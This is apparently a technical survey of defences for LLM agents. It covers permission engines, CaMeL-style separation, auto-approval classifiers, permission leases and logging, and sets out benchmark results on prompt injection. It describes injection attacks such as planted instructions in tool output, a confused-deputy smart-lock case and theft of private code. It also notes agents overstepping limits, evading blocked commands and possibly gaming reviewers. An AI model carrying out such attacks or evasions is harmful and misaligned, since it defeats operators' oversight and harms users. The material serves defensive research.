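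AC4A also covers agents that use a web browser. A configuration file links parts of a page to the same permissions, and before the agent sees the page, the software hides the parts the agent may not use. An agent without permission to create events would not see the "New event" button. However, elements that match no entry in the file stay visible, which reverses the deny-by-default principle. Sharma and Grossman chose this because most of a page is harmless headings and menus. But if a website changes its layout and an entry stops matching, the agent could see something the operator meant to hide.

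AC4A relies on the application to report correctly what each call accesses. If a calendar's function reports that a call reads only January when it also reads half of February, AC4A will let the agent see both. The operator can also weaken AC4A's protection by choosing what Sharma and Grossman call "YOLO" mode, in which a language model grants any permission the agent lacks. They say this mode offers no security beyond a log of the permissions granted.

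### Rules on the flow of information

An agent may be allowed to read a stranger's message and to unlock a door, but it should not unlock the door because of the message. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAGENT, a system designed to catch such sequences. It uses mandatory access control, in which central rules bind every program and no program can change them.

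SEAGENT builds a graph of each round of work, with users, agents, tools and databases as points and arrows showing where information or requests have passed between them. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its output is private or comes from an unverified source. Before a tool runs, SEAGENT checks the graph for forbidden paths. One rule blocks any path from an unverified external source to a tool that makes a moderately or highly sensitive change. Another blocks the path from sensitive personal data to the email-sending tool.

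Because the paths can pass through several agents, these rules also stop confused-deputy attacks. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, a user installs a web-search agent with hidden instructions to send the smart-lock agent a request to open the front door. The smart-lock agent is trustworthy and has permission to open the door, but SEAGENT blocks the request because it began with an unverified agent.

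SEAGENT's first rule is stricter than Meta's rule of two, which lets an agent read untrusted text and make changes as long as it has no access to sensitive data. SEAGENT's rule would probably stop the GitHub assistant from commenting after it had read strangers' issues. But SEAGENT is looser than Progent in that it allows any action that no rule matches.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

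CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, splits the agent into two models and an interpreter. The first model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second extracts information from untrusted text but cannot call tools. The interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the operator's policies before each tool call.

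If a user asks for a summary of the open issues to be posted as a comment on issue 745, the program fetches the issues, has the second model summarise them, and posts the result. Text in an issue cannot add a step, such as opening a private repository, because the model that wrote the program never received that text. The text can still distort the summary, but the interpreter tracks that the summary came from strangers' writing, so a policy can restrict where it goes.

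The separation does little without those policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with the policy checks switched off, and in one category 138 of 141 attacks succeeded against the model MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. Two other attacks succeeded with the checks off because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could call any tool the file named, so the file's contents again controlled which tools the agent used.

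CaMeL also needs tool suppliers to document their tools more fully. An ordinary agent can work out the structure of a tool's output by looking at it, but CaMeL has to write its program before any output exists. In tests reported in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL needed full descriptions of what every tool returns to achieve reasonable results. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) raises a separate problem with the restricted form of Python used for these programs. Some of Python's features make it hard to prove where information can flow, and a simpler language built for security would allow stronger guarantees.

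### What happened in tests

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates four settings: banking, Slack messaging, travel booking, and office work with email, calendars and files. The agent receives an ordinary request, such as paying a bill. The testers have planted an instruction to do something else, such as sending money to an attacker, in the data the agent's tools return. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent carries out the planted instruction. Utility is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes.

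| System | Attack test | Attack success without and with the system | Tasks still completed | Delay or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo with GPT-4o, by Shi and colleagues | 39.9% and 1.0% | Up to 7 percentage points fewer in a separate test | No delay reported |
| SEAGENT | AgentDojo, by Ji and colleagues | 39.1% and 0% | 68.3%, down from 73.0%, on another benchmark | 3 to 6 milliseconds per policy check; 1 to 4 seconds per task with its memory component |
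| CaMeL | AgentDojo with five models, in a separate test | Below 10% with CaMeL | Largest loss of any defence on four of the five models | 2.8 times the input tokens and 2.7 times the output tokens with GPT-4o |
| AC4A | None; two case studies | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

Ma, Li and colleagues, who built neither Progent nor CaMeL, report the separate test of both systems in *AutoDojo* (2026). The token figures for CaMeL are for the median task in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). Tokens are the units of text by which developers charge for models.

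Small differences near zero mean little, because AgentDojo sometimes counts a harmless action as a successful attack. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a case in which the user asks an agent to book one hotel and a planted review recommends another. The agent books the right hotel but quotes the reviews, and the benchmark counts the attack as successful because the answer contains the other hotel's name. Shi and colleagues left out the two hotel attacks, so their results do not cover the same set of attacks as everyone else's.

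Shi and colleagues tested Progent with every expansion approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. With the first policy and no updates, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time. With a security-conscious person reviewing the rules, none succeeded. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent cut attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

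GPT-4o dates from 2024, and some newer models resist AgentDojo's standard attacks much better on their own. Claude Sonnet 4 followed 6.8% of the planted instructions with no defence and 0.5% with Progent. Ma and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 followed only 0.3% with no defence. But in their tests, undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, also newer than GPT-4o, followed between 36.2% and 83.3%, depending on how much the user's request left open. Progent's benefit therefore depends on the model, and its headline result overstates that benefit for models that already resist these attacks. None of the tests in the table covers the strongest models of autumn 2026.

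AgentDojo's planted instructions are also fixed, so a defence can do well by recognising their wording. Ma and colleagues instead used software that revised the instructions according to whether earlier versions had worked. They tested ten defences, using three of AgentDojo's four settings in their main results. PIGuard, a classifier for detecting planted instructions, had blocked every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini. The revised attacks succeeded against it 28.0% of the time. They succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent.

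The results for DRIFT suggest that the check should not depend on a model's judgement. DRIFT limits an agent to a planned series of tool calls, but it also uses a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. Revising the attacks more than doubled their success rate against DRIFT on all three models in the main results, for example from 3.9% to 9.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. CaMeL has no such judge, and Ma and colleagues argue that rewording an attack cannot defeat it if its policies are correct.

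### Whether strict rules make agents useless

A low rate of successful attacks isn't enough to recommend a defense, because an agent that can do nothing is perfectly secure. A common objection to strict enforcement is that it blocks so many actions that nobody would want to use the agent.

Designs differ widely in how much they reduce task completion. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Progent lowered it by at most 7 percentage points, as did ROPE, which checks whether sensitive arguments can be traced back to the user. DRIFT lowered it by 18 points on GPT-4o-mini and about 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5, from 70.2% to 45.6%. CaMeL lowered it even more on most models. Strictness alone does not explain these losses, because the classifiers PIGuard and ProtectAI impose no rules on tool calls but still cut completed tasks by a quarter to a half by removing material the agent needed.

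SEAGENT's results are harder to interpret. Ji and colleagues measured its usefulness on API-Bank, a benchmark of ordinary tool-use tasks, rather than on AgentDojo. When they gave each task as a single request, SEAGENT did better than an unprotected agent on tasks needing one tool or at least three, but worse on those needing two. It wrongly blocked 5.1% of tasks needing three or more tools and none of the others. When its memory component carried information between rounds, correctness on two-tool tasks fell from 74.4% to 50.0%.

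Both of the wrongly blocked tasks involved Wikipedia, which SEAGENT had labelled as an unverified source. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling it as trusted. That would remove the false alarms, but anyone who can edit an article could then plant an instruction that the rule would not block.

The objection is strongest when the user leaves the decisions to outside text, for example by asking an agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. Ma and colleagues found undefended agents most vulnerable on such tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, standard attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two groups of more precise requests. Progent kept attack success at or below 11% in every group, partly because it often allowed only reading tools for the vaguest requests. An agent with only those tools can read the to-do list but cannot do most of the tasks on it.

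A design may also be impractical because it uses too many tokens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. On 17 tasks, output rose from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000, although part of the increase may be because the defended agent could try each task up to five times.

It makes sense for most operators to start with rules on tool calls, which have little downside and block most of the attacks in these tests. CaMeL makes more sense for an agent that reads strangers' text and also has access to secrets or money, because a leak or theft would be worse than failing some tasks. The benchmarks do not include any particular company's work, so an operator should also run its own typical tasks with and without the rules.

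### Credentials, sandboxes and the network

A policy engine that checks tool calls cannot monitor everything a tool does. If the engine allows an agent to run a test script, the script may open files and contact websites without making another tool call, so operators need further limits at a lower level.

**Short-lived credentials.** A token that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it the next day. Expiry also limits the damage if the operator is slow to revoke the token. It does little against a hijacked agent, which may need only a few seconds, so the token should also grant as little access as possible. Zhou and Zhang mention Macaroons, one type of token that lets its holder add restrictions but not remove them, so an agent can narrow the token's access before passing it to a sub-agent.

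A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a container or a virtual machine, in which the agent's tools run. The operator puts in only the files the task needs and leaves out personal credentials and access to neighbouring systems. A script inside the sandbox can then delete only what the sandbox contains. Tool servers also need to be isolated, because they often run code the operator did not write. AgentBound, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, confines servers that use the Model Context Protocol. Sandboxes can also be misconfigured, and NIST, NSA and CISA expect agents to find such errors.

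A **network allowlist** names the destinations a sandbox may contact. To enforce it, the operator sends all traffic through a gateway, a server that passes on permitted requests, refuses the rest and records both. The operator must block every other way out, including direct connections to IP addresses. The operator must also control domain name lookups, because a program can hide data in the names it looks up.

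An allowlist controls where traffic goes, but not what it contains. If the GitHub assistant can reach GitHub, a planted instruction could make it publish private code in a repository the attacker can read. *Operationalizing CaMeL* likewise notes that a sandbox that permits outgoing email also permits a plausible message full of stolen data. When traffic is encrypted, a simple gateway can read little more than the destination's name.

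Browser agents can be inspected more closely because nearly every action on a website ends in an HTTP request, the standard message from a browser to a web server. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which applies its rules to those requests. Rules about clicks would be useless, since a click can trigger any action. ceLLMate can refuse a purchase whichever buttons the agent pressed, provided the website's developers have identified which requests make purchases.

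### What enforcement cannot guarantee

Shi and colleagues prove that Progent never adds a permission without approval. The proof covers only calls that reach Progent, so it does not establish that the agent is safe. They also offer a version that sits between the agent and its outside tools and requires no change to the agent's code. This version cannot check tools built into the agent, so a coding agent with a built-in command line could bypass it.

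A rule's restrictions can also be lost before they reach the service that applies them. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential that permits sending any mail. The mail service finds the credential valid and delivers the summary to Bob, even though every component has worked as designed. To prevent this, the operator must enforce the limits on recipient and content either at the mail service or before the request reaches it.

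Checking each call separately does not enforce limits that apply to a whole task. Suppose a user asks for one item, and the agent delegates the purchase to two other agents, each allowed to buy one. Both can stay within their limits while the user receives two items. A single agent can also buy twice if its first order times out and it retries, because the first order may have gone through. Zhou and Zhang propose a shared record in which an agent must reserve the item before ordering it. Every retry should carry the same identifier so that a shop able to detect duplicates can recognise it.

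Even complete enforcement cannot stop an agent from misusing a permission it needs. Ji and colleagues showed this with CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door and said that her ID was in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker had added text to the message that replaced the daughter's ID with his own, so the agent gave him access. CaMeL's developers regard a similar case, in which a document directs a payment, as outside what the design defends against. A stricter policy could refuse any ID taken from a message, but it would also block the daughter's ID.

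The test results are even less informative about agents that overstep their limits without an attacker. Ji and colleagues assume that agents exceed their permissions only when hostile input prompts them to, and AgentDojo measures only whether planted instructions succeed. A deny-by-default engine such as Progent would refuse a forbidden call whatever led the agent to make it. SEAGENT might not, because its rules match paths that begin with an unverified source or private data. If an agent decided by itself to delete a trusted folder, the deletion would match none of these rules, and SEAGENT would allow it.

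## Widening permissions under supervision

Some tasks need more than the starting permissions. The GitHub assistant, for example, needs write access to fix a failing build. The operator can grant that access for that task and revoke it afterwards, or add it to the starting permissions, so that the assistant has it in every later task.

Temporary and lasting extensions of an agent's permissions need different evidence. A temporary extension only has to make sense for the current task, so a person or a program can compare the request with what the user asked for. A lasting one covers tasks nobody has thought of yet, so the operator has to rely on a record of how the agent has behaved. People can easily confuse the two, as when someone clicks "always allow" to get rid of a prompt and makes a lasting change without looking at any record.

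### Asking a person

The obvious way to supervise an extension of an agent's permissions is to have the agent ask the user first. Claude Code, a coding agent, used to do this by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic, its developer, reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

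Most commands are harmless and should be approved, so those rates don't prove that people had stopped reading. An experiment in the August post gives stronger evidence. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue. The testers were in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code, and Anthropic was promoting an alternative to prompts. But even if three times as many testers had refused, most would still have approved the dangerous command.

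Many users also switch the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working on files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect. Approving `python3 setup.py`, for example, authorises whatever code the script contains, even though the command looks routine. A better prompt would list the files that will change and, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests, show whether the user can undo the action.

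*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people supervise an AI assistant better when they set rules in advance. The 113 participants, none with a software background, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group approved or refused every action, a second decided only on actions a model had flagged, and a third wrote rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

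The group that reviewed everything blocked 60% of the overreaching actions, the second group 54%, and the rule-writers only 40%. The rule-writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. In the second group, the model had flagged all seven overreaching actions for every participant, yet people approved 46% of them. The sessions were short and had no real stakes. The comparison is also not fully randomised, because Yan assigned some later recruits only to the rule-writing group. The results still suggest that a correct warning is of limited use if a tired or trusting person makes the final decision.

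Asking the user first has some value. *DelegationBench* (2026) cites tests in which agents exceeded their authorisation in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so less often when they had asked. People will probably read permission prompts more carefully if there are few of them and each one matters.

### Letting a model approve

An operator can give the job of approval to a second model. Claude Code's auto mode works this way, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026. A tool call goes through these steps:

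1. Reading and searching files go ahead, because they change nothing.
2. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, since the user can review them through version control.
3. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether the user authorised them.
4. The classifier makes a quick first pass that errs towards blocking, then takes a slower look at anything it flagged.
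5. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might bias it toward approval, or the tools' output, which might contain planted instructions.

Measured error rates vary widely with the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent evaluation, which used 128 requests with a clear purpose but unclear scope or risk.

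| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026: 52 real cases of overreach and 10,000 ordinary tool calls | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, March 2026: 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026: 253 actions on ambiguous tasks | 81.0% | 31.9%, among the 160 actions that reached the classifier |
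| Anthropic, August 2026: the commands planted among the 1,053 testers' prompts | 11% | Not reported |

The 17% comes from 52 cases, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the repository's history.

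The second step partly explains the 81%. More than a third of the actions that Ji and colleagues evaluated were edits inside the project folder, which never reached the classifier. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often edited the underlying files and got the same effect. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions it did check. The tasks were deliberately difficult and Anthropic has changed the classifier since, so these figures don't predict its performance in ordinary use. But they undermine the assumption that edits inside a project are safe to allow without a check.

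Anthropic also reports that outside testers made 720 prompt injection attempts against its recent models in auto mode, and that none succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded with the permission checks off, so the test mostly measured the models' own resistance. Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant permission prompts, but notes that it still lets through 11% of the dangerous commands and asks for more independent confirmation. He doubts that any version could stop a malicious software package whose installation looks like ordinary setup, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

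Other developers have built similar systems. In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a reviewer agent decides in place of a person whether the coding agent Codex may act outside its sandbox. The sandbox's limits on files and network access stay in place, so a mistaken approval doesn't remove them for later actions. OpenAI stops the run after repeated refusals, in case Codex is trying to game the reviewer.

Model approval makes the most sense for routine requests that people would otherwise approve without reading. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

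### Whether a person can stay involved at every step

US officials disagreed about keeping a human in the loop at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, according to the government-technology news site MeriTalk (2026). Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, argued that a human must always be in the loop. He also wanted to prevent personal and law-enforcement information from leaving agency networks through AI. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, questioned whether agencies could keep a person involved at every step after cutbacks and with limited contract support. He wanted AI tools to do the work and report back, under restricted privileges and continuous monitoring. He was not proposing to trust agents with more access, and said he would not give an agent his own privileges.

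The evidence on approval fatigue favours Rojas for routine steps, since a person answering the fiftieth prompt of a session provides little protection and is expensive to employ. Phogat has the better case for actions that cannot be undone, because even if monitoring reveals that an agent has sent out a law-enforcement record, it cannot retrieve the record.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners take a position that could accommodate both. They would require human approval before high-impact actions, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. They advise operators to classify actions by likelihood, potential impact and reversibility. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that made this decision could exempt itself.

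*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform where agents can read logs and edit the user's project and data folders without asking. They must ask before submitting a computing job or writing anywhere else in the user's home directory. The developers added the second restriction because an agent could otherwise change its own permission settings by editing a configuration file.

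### Letting permissions expire

Even a sound approval can leave an agent with access it no longer needs. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works and found that only 72 dealt with agents' authority. Those 72 described ways to grant and check permissions, but almost none to withdraw them during use or let them expire.

A lease solves part of this problem because it expires without anyone having to remember to revoke it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend issuing credentials for privileged actions only when needed and having them expire when the job is done. GitHub can already give some apps tokens that last one hour and work only on named repositories. Parkinson and colleagues point out that for a shorter lease, the operator needs a way to revoke the token early or a proxy that stops passing on requests.

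Operators should combine leases with approval by a person or a model, because a lease alone does not ensure that the request was sensible. Access approved by mistake then ends when the lease expires. Short leases need more frequent renewal, which brings back approval fatigue if a person approves every one.

### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026 Parkinson and colleagues proposed "elastic least privilege", which lets an agent extend its own permissions within fixed limits and charges it for each minute it holds them. The idea of pricing access is older. A 2004 report for the US intelligence community suggested tokens of risk, each representing a day's on-screen access to one document by an average person with Secret clearance. Designers of later schemes worried that people would find budgeting a burden, but software can compare prices at every step without that burden.

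A credential issuer outside the model keeps the accounts and grants the permissions. Its settings in the proposal's GitHub example are:

| Part | What it does | Setting in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting permissions | Cost nothing to hold | Reading issues in public repositories A and D |
| Envelope | Sets the most the agent can obtain unless its owner changes the policy | Reading and writing code in 50 repositories, and opening pull requests |
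| Ceiling | Forbids certain operations and combinations at any price | No deletion, no administrative changes, and nothing that breaks the rule of two |
| Lease | Limits how long the agent can hold each extra permission | 60 minutes for reading, 20 for writing |
| Budget | Pays for extra permissions | 600 units at most, refilling at 5 units a minute |

The agent pays for all its extra permissions together:

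cost per minute = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

There is one term in the brackets for each extra permission.

- **w is the permission's power.** Reading counts as 1, writing as 3, and administering, such as changing who has access, as 9.
- **s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination.** If φ is the fraction of the combination already present, s = 1/(1 − φ). The rule of two concerns three elements, so s is 1.5 with one element present and 3 with two. The issuer refuses the third.
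- **h makes repeated requests more expensive.** It starts at 1. Each earlier request, including a refused one, adds 0.25 × 2^(−t/30), where t is the number of minutes since that request. The surcharge therefore halves every 30 minutes. The issuer fixes h for each permission when it grants it.

Because s multiplies the whole sum, a permission that brings the session closer to a forbidden combination also increases how much each permission the agent already holds adds to the total. An agent therefore gains nothing by assembling a dangerous set of permissions through many small requests.

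The issuer grants a request only if the budget could cover the new rate for ten minutes. Otherwise, the issuer asks the owner, who can approve extra budget for those permissions alone. When the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws everything beyond the starting permissions. The agent can see how much of the budget each option would use and can return a permission early to stop it from using more.

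### A build fix and a hijacked summary

In the first worked example, a user asks the agent to fix a failing build in repository A. The session already includes untrusted input, because strangers can write issues, so s is 1.5 and reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds a second element and raises s to 3. Reading and writing together would use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute.

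The agent first takes only read access and finds the fault in six minutes, which uses 9 units. It then requests write access. The earlier request raises h for this one to about 1.22, so the new rate is 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3), or about 14 units a minute. Six minutes later, the agent has uploaded the fix and returned both permissions. The job uses about 93 units in total. Taking both permissions at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would have used 240 units.

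Much of that reduction comes from returning the permissions promptly. If the agent had taken both at the start and returned them after the same 12 minutes, its total would have been 144 units.

In the second example, the agent is summarising issues in repository D when it reads a planted instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. Two minutes into the task, it begins requesting read access to one private repository after another. Private code is the second element of the forbidden combination, so s is 3. Each new request also adds more units than the last, and the total rises from 3.5 units a minute to 49.3 by the eighth repository.

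Four minutes after the first request, the agent tries to open a pull request on D, through which it could publish the code. The issuer refuses because this would complete the forbidden combination. When the budget cannot support a ninth repository, the issuer asks the owner and adds later requests to the same question, so the owner sees one strange request for 22 private repositories during an issue summary instead of 22 separate prompts. About ten minutes later, the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight repositories. A later attempt to open a pull request also fails because the session has already handled private code.

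The agent still had access to each of the eight repositories for 11 to 18 minutes, which is long enough to read a lot of code. The ceiling prevented publication only because the labels on the tools were correct. The attack also used up the budget, which would take two hours to refill completely. In the meantime, legitimate tasks might be unable to get the access they need.

### The limit on extra authority

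The budget limits how much extra authority an agent can hold over time, even if the agent is hijacked or ignores the prices. Multiply each extra permission's power by the minutes the agent holds it, so that write access for 20 minutes counts as 60. Over any period, the total cannot exceed:

budget at the start + refill during the period + credit approved by the owner

This follows from the cost formula. Since s and h are never below 1, the agent uses at least as much budget each minute as the power of the permissions it holds, and it cannot use more than it had or received. If it starts with a full budget and gets no credit from the owner, the power it holds each minute can add up to at most 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 over an hour. That equals 15 read permissions, or five write permissions, held for the whole hour. In the GitHub example s is always at least 1.5, which lowers the maximum to 600.

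The guarantee holds only if every route to a resource passes through the issuer, including routes through tool servers that keep their own keys. The issuer must also be able to revoke credentials promptly, since any delay adds to the exposure. Most importantly, the limit applies to access, not to harm. A secret can leak in seconds, so Parkinson and colleagues would either forbid irreversible actions or require approval for each use.

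Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers in both examples to illustrate how the model behaves. They also ran a short simulation, but nobody has tested the proposal with real agents, so it is unclear whether agents would respond to the prices. In the earlier experiment, labels showing each tool's privilege and cost mainly delayed the switch to stronger tools. The ceiling and the enforced budget are therefore the more dependable parts of the design, though the budget has to be large enough for the agent to do its work.

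### Making a wider permission permanent

Parkinson and colleagues suggest an automatic check of the records that proposes adding a permission to an agent's starting set when the agent has leased it in a preset share of its recent tasks. The same check proposes removing starting permissions that the agent has not used. The owner decides in both cases, because frequent use shows that the agent needs a permission, but not that it is safe to hold all the time.

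A history of approvals is weak evidence that an agent is safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that people who repeatedly approve the same thing may be acting from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than from greater trust in the agent.

Phased deployment increases an agent's access and autonomy in steps. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners set no numerical thresholds for it. *PegasusAI Studio* offers a simple scale for the steps. At "assist", the agent proposes changes and the user makes them. At "approve", the agent acts but needs confirmation for anything consequential, and at "autopilot" it acts without confirmation. The GitHub assistant could begin by suggesting code for a developer to copy in. It could then write to a separate branch with approval, and later without it. A person could still approve every merge into the main code.

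Before each step, an operator could require:

- a recurring task that needs the wider permission;
- an agreed number of tasks without a violation, counting any forbidden action that a reviewer stopped;
- tests of the wider permission in a sandbox, including tests with planted instructions;
- a rehearsal showing that it can withdraw the permission quickly.

The operator should also repeat Parisel's check for links between agents, because giving the GitHub assistant write access to a shared folder can let it do whatever the folder's other readers can do.

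The criteria for rolling back permissions should be easier to meet than those for widening them, because a needless rollback usually causes only delay. The agent should return to the previous level after a confirmed violation, during a monitoring failure, and whenever its model or tools change. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend restricting permissions automatically when monitoring detects unexpected behaviour, and keeping a known-good version of the system to return to. Writing these rules down before deployment helps, because people who have come to depend on an agent will be reluctant to restrict it.

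### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent breaks its limits with probability p on each task, independently of the other tasks. The chance of completing n tasks in a row without a violation is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n tasks without a violation, the operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 3/n.

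After 300 tasks without a violation, the 95% upper bound on an agent's violation rate is about 1%. An agent that exceeds its permissions in 1% of tasks still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 without a violation. If the operator then gives it 1,000 tasks a month, that rate would produce about ten violations a month. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tasks without a violation. A single violation among the first 300 tasks raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

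Whether 1% is acceptable depends on the permission. It may be fine for drafting comments that a person checks, but it is far too high for deleting customer records.

The calculation assumes that the operator would have noticed every violation. If its monitoring catches only half of them, 300 apparently clean tasks are consistent with a violation rate of about 2%. The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent, which is hard to achieve. An agent that produces the same nightly report 300 times has mostly repeated one test, so its record is weak evidence of how it would handle an unusual request.

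When the model changes, the operator has to start counting again, because the 300 tasks in the record show only how the old model behaved. The new model may be better on average and still fail on a task that the old one handled safely.

New tools cause a similar problem. An agent with only read access could not have overwritten a file, so its clean record is no evidence of how it will use write access. Every widening is partly a guess because the record always comes from narrower permissions. The operator can reduce the uncertainty by testing the wider permission in a sandbox, or by having the agent propose changes and counting how many a reviewer rejects.

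A clean record is even weaker evidence that an agent will withstand an attack, because the 3/n limit applies only if future tasks resemble past ones, and an attacker chooses what the agent reads. If one planted instruction in 10,000 would hijack the agent, ordinary work might never reveal it, but an attacker who found it could use it every time. An operator that widens an agent's access after a clean record therefore still needs to keep the ban on dangerous combinations, whose protection does not depend on the agent's past behaviour.

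## Monitoring what an agent does

Monitoring addresses harm that permissions can't prevent, because nobody can foresee every way a permitted action might go wrong. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) answer critics who would rather constrain agents than monitor them by arguing that constraints depend on somebody having predicted the failure. They also report that the share of agents' tools that take direct action, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

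An operator has to record what its agents do, keep the records where the agents can't change them, judge which actions look wrong, and make sure somebody responds.

### What to record

Operators must write down what they expect an agent to do before they can recognise unexpected activity. Practice 3 of the October 2026 document from NIST, NSA and CISA is called "Monitor for Unexpected Activity". According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, operators following this practice should define each agent's security boundary and scope of action, then monitor its reasoning, outputs and trajectory (the whole series of steps it takes). For the GitHub assistant, the policy engine's rules already define most of the boundary.

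Investigators often can't reproduce what an agent did because its model's outputs vary. ExecutiveGov reports that this problem came up at a May 2026 NIST workshop on AI incidents. An agent therefore needs fuller logs than an ordinary program, covering what the model had read as well as what the agent did.

Suppose the assistant posts its summary on issue 745. A useful entry might look like this:

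```
time            2026-11-12 09:14:07 UTC
session         4821, step 17
agent           issue-assistant, model version 6, software build 52
user            m.okafor
request         "Summarise the open issues and post it on 745"
read so far     issues 731, 738 and 745 (includes text by outside users)
tool            add_comment
arguments       repository "acme/website", issue 745
comment text    stored separately, fingerprint 9f2c...
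rule            ask before add_comment on issue 745
decision        m.okafor approved at 09:14:05
credential      token no. 309, expires 10:00
result          success, comment no. 88213
previous entry  fingerprint 41be...
```

If the comment contains a malicious link, an investigator can see that the assistant had read three issues and check those first for a planted instruction. The entry also shows that a person approved the comment two seconds before it went out. The credential line gives the token's number instead of the token, so someone who steals the log doesn't get access to GitHub.

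The log also needs to record refused calls, because they show what the agent tried to do. According to National Law Review, the October document includes rejected actions and tool calls among the evidence to preserve after an incident.

### Where to record it

No single log covers everything an agent does.

| Place | What its log covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The text the model receives and writes, including any written reasoning | What the tools do afterwards |
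| Surrounding software | Tool calls, arguments, approvals, refusals and sub-agents | What a script does once it is running |
| Host, the machine where the tools run | Programs started and files opened | Why the agent started them |
| Network | Destinations, times and amounts of data | Usually the content, if the traffic is encrypted |
| Identity system | Logins, new tokens and changes to permissions | What the holder of a token does with it |

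Suppose a coding agent runs a test script that steals a password file. The software running the agent logs one ordinary call to run a script. The host's log shows that the script opened the password file, and the network log shows that it sent data to an unfamiliar address. An investigator needs all three logs, with the same session number and synchronised clocks, to reconstruct the theft.

Participants in the NIST workshop warned that conventional monitoring of networks, machines and identities may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents. ExecutiveGov reports that the participants' technical priorities include recording the model's reasoning.

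In National Law Review's summary, practice 3 covers the model, the surrounding software (which the document calls the harness), the host and the network, but not the identity system. Operators should monitor that too. If someone steals an agent's token and uses it from another computer, the agent's own software won't log it, but the identity system and the service that accepted the token may. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes separate NIST advice, also from October 2026, that would make each agent's identity distinct and traceable to whoever launched it.

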